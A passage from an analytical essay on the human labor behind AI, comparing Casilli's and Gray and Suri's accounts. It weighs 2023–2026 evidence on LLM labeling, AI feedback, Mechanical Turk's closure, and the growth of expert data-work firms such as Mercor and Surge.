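ChatGPT appeared three years after the French book and seemed to need no special training for each new use. Predictions of the end of work followed. In an interview published by IHU Unisinos (2023), Casilli described such talk as worship of progress and marketing slogans, and said people should worry more about work becoming insecure and fragmented.

The English edition extends the 2020 paper's argument to generative AI. According to Lamoureux's summary, these systems still need preparation, verification and impersonation after their release. Language models need people to check and update their recognition of foreign languages and regional accents, and people sometimes stand in for supposedly intelligent systems that spot shoplifters on security cameras. Checking accent recognition is a fair example of verification. The shoplifting case shows that companies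 still pass people off as AI, but it doesn't show that a chatbot needs people to do this.

Casilli also considers synthetic data, which software generates. He says the most reliable data are still those that users of apps and social networks have organized or micro-workers have labeled. Even if he is right, micro-workers may lose their jobs, because a company will accept less reliable data if they are good enough and much cheaper, just as the luxury travel company accepted people in Madagascar in place of an algorithm.

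In the 2025 chapter, he calls the situation "Sisyphean", after the Greek king condemned to roll a boulder uphill forever, because the more AI developers try to automate human tasks, the more human data they need. One of his examples of what is hard for machines is the question of how many feet fit in a shoe. It comes from a 2020 article about GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and today's chatbots can answer it. His larger point about data could still be right, but examples of what AI can't yet do are poor evidence that it will always need human data.

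### What Casilli makes of Gray and Suri

Casilli treats Gray and Suri as allies, and the 2020 paper cites their last-mile paradox with approval. Its one criticism is that the existing literature, including their work, gives "only the global picture" and doesn't examine what micro-workers do at each stage of making AI. That criticism is a little unfair to *Ghost Work*, in which the couch labelers prepare data and Ayesha steps in while a service is running. But Gray and Suri didn't separate the roles as clearly as the paper does, and J.'s kind of checking matters more to the French argument than to theirs.

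The 2021 essay only lists "automation last mile" with heteromation as related ideas. In the 2025 chapter, Casilli says his notion of "inconspicuous production", the unnoticed part of every job, "expands upon" ghost work. He describes ghost work as a term for the uncredited people who train AI. This description is too narrow, since Gray and Suri also studied people who caption videos and find sales leads.

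Lamoureux's and The Tall Rob Report's reviews of the English edition mention no disagreement with Gray and Suri. In *Waiting for Robots*, a post inviting readers to preorder the book, Casilli even says the book is about "the Paradox of Automation", though he doesn't name Gray and Suri.

Gray and Suri think human work continues mainly because people keep thinking of new things to automate. Tubaro and colleagues add that a finished product still needs people. J.'s assistant was already on sale when she started, and by their reasoning someone would have to keep checking it even if its maker had no more new ideas.

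## Can AI systems now do the data work themselves?

J. and the other French workers did their tasks in 2017 and 2018, before chatbots could follow written instructions. AI systems can now do much of that work, especially labeling text. In 2026 people still label data for very low pay, though some report getting less work. Meanwhile, firms that hire lawyers, doctors and other experts to train AI are growing fast.

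### Labeling by language models

In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers sort tweets and news articles, for example by topic. They checked both sets of labels against those of trained research assistants, which they treated as correct. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label.

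Models have improved a great deal since then, but even a model that is accurate on average can lead researchers to wrong conclusions. In 2025 Joachim Baumann and colleagues had 18 models redo 37 labeling tasks from published social science, then checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusions as people's. Even with the best models, about one conclusion in three was wrong. Suppose a model labels 95 percent of tweets correctly, but most of its mistakes make one party's tweets look angrier than they are. A study of which party is angrier could then get the wrong answer. To catch this, a researcher with 50,000 tweets might have people label 500 of them, which would still require human labeling, but 99 percent less of it.

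The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 Swiss study, which found that up to 46 percent of the marketplace's workers were already using AI models to complete their tasks. Workers in the study did a writing task, summarizing medical abstracts, so the share was probably lower among people who outlined objects in photos. But if workers are submitting ChatGPT's answers, companies have an obvious reason to use ChatGPT directly instead of paying them.

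Simple text labeling therefore looks like a temporary task, as Gray and Suri would expect. Some of the French workers gave five ways of asking about the weather, and a language model can now write fifty in seconds. Their voice recordings, with real accents, are harder to replace, which matches the 2020 study's prediction. This doesn't show that AI production needs fewer people overall, because the companies that stopped buying one kind of label may be paying for other work.

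### Training without a person for every example

Chatbots learned to give helpful answers partly from people's ratings. A worker compared two answers to the same question and picked the better one. Developers used many such choices to train a second program to predict which answers people would prefer, then trained the chatbot to give answers that this program scored highly.

With AI feedback, a language model compares the answers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a version of this in 2022. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, and a model used them to judge which of two answers was less harmful. Anthropic still used people's choices to teach the chatbot to be helpful, so the method replaced much, but not all, of the rating work.

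Models can also write the training examples. A developer might ask a model for 100,000 customer complaints, use another program to remove duplicates and nonsense, and train a smaller model on the rest. The filtering is important. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models learns from the previous one's unfiltered output, rare content disappears first and quality gradually collapses. Mixing in human writing helps, but developers can often take it from the web without hiring anyone. Casilli could still count that writing as digital labor, but it creates no work for micro-workers.

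Reinforcement learning, which the 2020 French study described as suited only to special domains such as games, has made a bigger difference. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that this trial-and-error method could also train a model, R1-Zero, to solve math and programming problems. The math problems had known answers and the programming problems had automatic tests, so a simple program could mark the model's many attempts at each problem right or wrong. The training then made successful lines of reasoning more likely. The model's score on a difficult American high-school math contest rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent, without anyone rating its attempts or writing out solutions for it to copy.

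Known answers and automatic tests provided the feedback for training R1-Zero, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For its main model, R1, DeepSeek had people clean up some of the training examples.

Office work has no such rules, so companies create them. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with experts, bought the startup Deeptune in 2026. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practice in. For example, in a copy of an accounting program, a computer can check whether an agent entered an invoice in the right account. But someone has to build the copy, invent the task and decide what counts as success.

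Suppose an accountant spends five hours writing one such task and a model attempts it 10,000 times. Grading those attempts by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 800 hours. This example supports Gray and Suri's prediction that automation creates new human tasks, but the new task can take far less time than the one it replaces.

Another startup, Ooak, builds simulated environments and licenses companies' internal data. It says it has passed $100 million in annualized revenue (Shao 2026, *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*). The internal data, like the nurse's notes, come from people's ordinary jobs, so a developer that licenses them may have less reason to hire people to make examples.

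### Who checks the output?

People were still checking released products in 2025, as the French study predicted. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July that year and interviewed 15 of them. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, quotes Kirn Gill II, who rates Google's search results for a contractor called Telus. Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm, and Gill ranks the results by how well they meet the user's needs. Other workers rate chatbots' answers or try to provoke a model into saying something false or offensive.

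These checks are often hurried. Many employers set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers given one said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent of respondents said they regularly got tasks they had not had enough training for. These are complaints about employers, but the conditions also make the workers easier to replace, because software only has to match the checking done by people who are rushed and undertrained.

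Some employers seem to be trying to automate data work. In September 2025 Wired reported that GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products. Internal documents suggested that the company was using raters' work to train a system to do the rating automatically. For *An AI job boom?*, Yang (2026) interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia, who often didn't know whether a person or an AI agent assessed their finished tasks.

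HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in May 2025, shows how people and models can divide the work of checking a chatbot's answers. A group of 262 doctors wrote nearly 49,000 criteria for good answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A language model then applies the criteria each time someone tests a chatbot, so the doctors don't have to read the new answers.

Writing such criteria takes skill. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, a client called Anna asked whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. A checker who knew only Anna's question would have passed the answer.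 But once an expert has added the deadline to a grading sheet, a model can check for it in every later answer.

So having people read each answer may be temporary, even if the need for human standards lasts. The evidence supports the French study's claim that finished products still need people, but not the further idea that human checking grows in proportion to AI use, since doctors don't have to rewrite their criteria for each new answer.

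### People behind "automated" services

In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Albert Saniger with defrauding investors in his shopping app, nate, which had raised more than $40 million. The app was meant to complete a purchase from any online shop with one tap, and Saniger had told investors that AI did this. According to the indictment, the software completed effectively none of the purchases by itself. Hundreds of contractors in a call center in the Philippines filled in the orders by hand.

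The indictment describes the same kind of impersonation that the French researchers found at the luxury travel start-up, but on a larger scale. The case also fits Irani's observation that investors pay more for a software company than for a labor company. But it shows nate's need for money rather than what AI production requires, and today's agents could fill in many of those orders themselves.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity mention cases that are harder to dismiss, such as technicians who guide "autonomous" vehicles from hundreds of miles away. The software does most of the driving, and people handle what it can't. This is the cycle Gray and Suri describe, though how much work it provides depends on how many vehicles one technician can look after.

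### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Mechanical Turk in July 2026, announced on August 25 that it would close the marketplace, and closed it on September 30. According to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), the closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers as an option in two other Amazon services, one for labeling data and one for human review of a model's predictions.

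Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes the closure from the workers' side. She began working on Mechanical Turk full time in 2015, when an illness forced her to find work she could do at home, and later became an organizer with Turkopticon. Only some workers saw the banner announcing the closure, and most of the workers she came across heard about it from one another. Amazon's email arrived two days later, and workers had about a month to replace the income.

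For these workers, the job was temporary, but it is less clear whether their tasks also ended. Amazon said only that it had made an "assessment". Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organizer, said that the marketplace had been declining for years as Amazon neglected it and workers moved to its rivals. She also said that some insurance and travel companies still relied on it and were scrambling to find another platform, which suggests that chatbots could not yet do those tasks well enough.

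Some of the work had already left open marketplaces. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, describe a French platform that launched as a local version of Mechanical Turk and then began managing projects for its clients. Larger platforms such as Appen and Clickworker also increasingly hire, train and supervise teams for particular projects. A company with confidential data has good reason to use such a team rather than post the data where thousands of strangers can see it. Kauffman's view that the labor "is still needed" is therefore plausible, but the closure is weak evidence either way.

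### Low-paid work in 2025 and 2026

Yang's interviews give the most direct evidence that micro-work continues. Most of the ten workers did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images for drones, self-driving cars and vending machines. They typically earned A$6 a day (about US$4) or less. Chinese platforms often paid only after an answer passed review, so workers could spend hours on tasks and receive nothing. Companies had also begun recruiting disabled people through local government programs, because workers with few other options were less likely to quit.

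All ten said they were getting less work as AI advanced, and that their remaining tasks were harder and took longer. This gives some support to both accounts, since low-paid data work has survived, as Casilli expected, and its content has changed, as Gray and Suri expected. But ten people are too few to show how fast the work is shrinking, and some of them may have lost tasks to other workers rather than to software.

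In the United States, respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for such time. A quarter relied on public assistance. About a third had a disability, and many valued being able to work from home. The typical respondent had been with their employer for one year. The organizers recruited participants through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted people with grievances. Still, the results suggest that bad conditions also exist in rich countries.

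The workforce also differs a lot from one country to another, according to *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*. In Venezuela, two thirds of the workers surveyed between 2020 and 2022 were men, over half had a university degree, and three quarters got most of their income from data work. In Brazil in 2023, almost two thirds were women, and only about a third relied on data work alone. A fall in demand would therefore hurt the Venezuelans more, even if each country lost the same number of tasks.

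Radha Basu, who heads the annotation company iMerit, is more optimistic. In *iMerit's Radha Basu on how AI is reshaping India's data annotation jobs* (Ananthu, 2026), she expects Indian workers to move from labeling data to evaluating models and looking for their weaknesses. Some surely will, but her company sells these services, and a worker who was quick at drawing boxes around objects may not have the medical or legal knowledge that clients now want.

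### The boom in expert work

The pay for experts can be hundreds of times higher, so that one hour of a specialist's time costs as much as two months of the cheapest labeling. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for civil rights attorneys. Yang's interviewees said specialists in rich countries could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but that such tasks were rare and hard to get.

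Mercor is the best-documented of the firms that sell this work. Weinberg and Hornstein report, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, that its financial documents show revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that build the large general-purpose models. About two thirds of revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting titled *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which implies roughly $400 million for human work in six months.

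Headcounts are much less reliable. Foody says Mercor's network includes more than five million experts. Komo's *What is Mercor?* (2026) cites the company's claim that it pays more than $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors. That averages about $50 each a day, or less than eight minutes' pay at the attorneys' rate, so most of them must earn much less per hour or work only occasionally, and an expert's job can be as temporary as a micro-worker's.

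Mercor's competitors are large too. Meta paid $14.3 billion in 2025 for 49 percent of Scale AI (Palazzolo and Weinberg, *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*). Moreau's *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026) puts Surge AI's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion, up from more than $1 billion the year before. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, estimated in 2025 that the company worked with over a million contractors. Adding up different firms' contractor counts could overstate the number of people doing this work, because one person can sign up with several firms and do nothing for any of them.

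This spending is strong evidence that AI production still needed human data work in 2026. But it doesn't show that micro-work persists, because paying a lawyer to grade legal arguments doesn't replace the wages of someone who circled tomatoes. In September 2025, for example, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 of its general annotators and planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold. As Gray and Suri predicted, new tasks appeared when old ones ended, but the new tasks went to different people.

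Mercor seems to be preparing to use less human work per dollar of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, it kept 33 percent of its revenue after direct costs, which are mostly contractors' pay, and it reportedly expects to keep 56 percent by 2030. Contractors could then receive at most 44 cents of each dollar, down from about 67. Their total pay would still rise if Mercor's revenue grew by more than about half, and the company expects to grow quickly. But some researchers think simulated environments may replace human feedback in some settings, and Mercor has a stake in that outcome through its purchase of Deeptune.

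Foody argues that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He points to more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with work that nobody has yet tested the models on. He is using Gray and Suri's paradox to sell a service, and his argument assumes that models will need fresh human help in one occupation after another. Research by Surge casts some doubt on that assumption. According to AI Engineer, Surge trained a model in a simulated customer-support organization in 2026, and the model also got better at tasks outside it. If skills carry over widely enough, AI companies could do without fresh human help in many of the 800 occupations.
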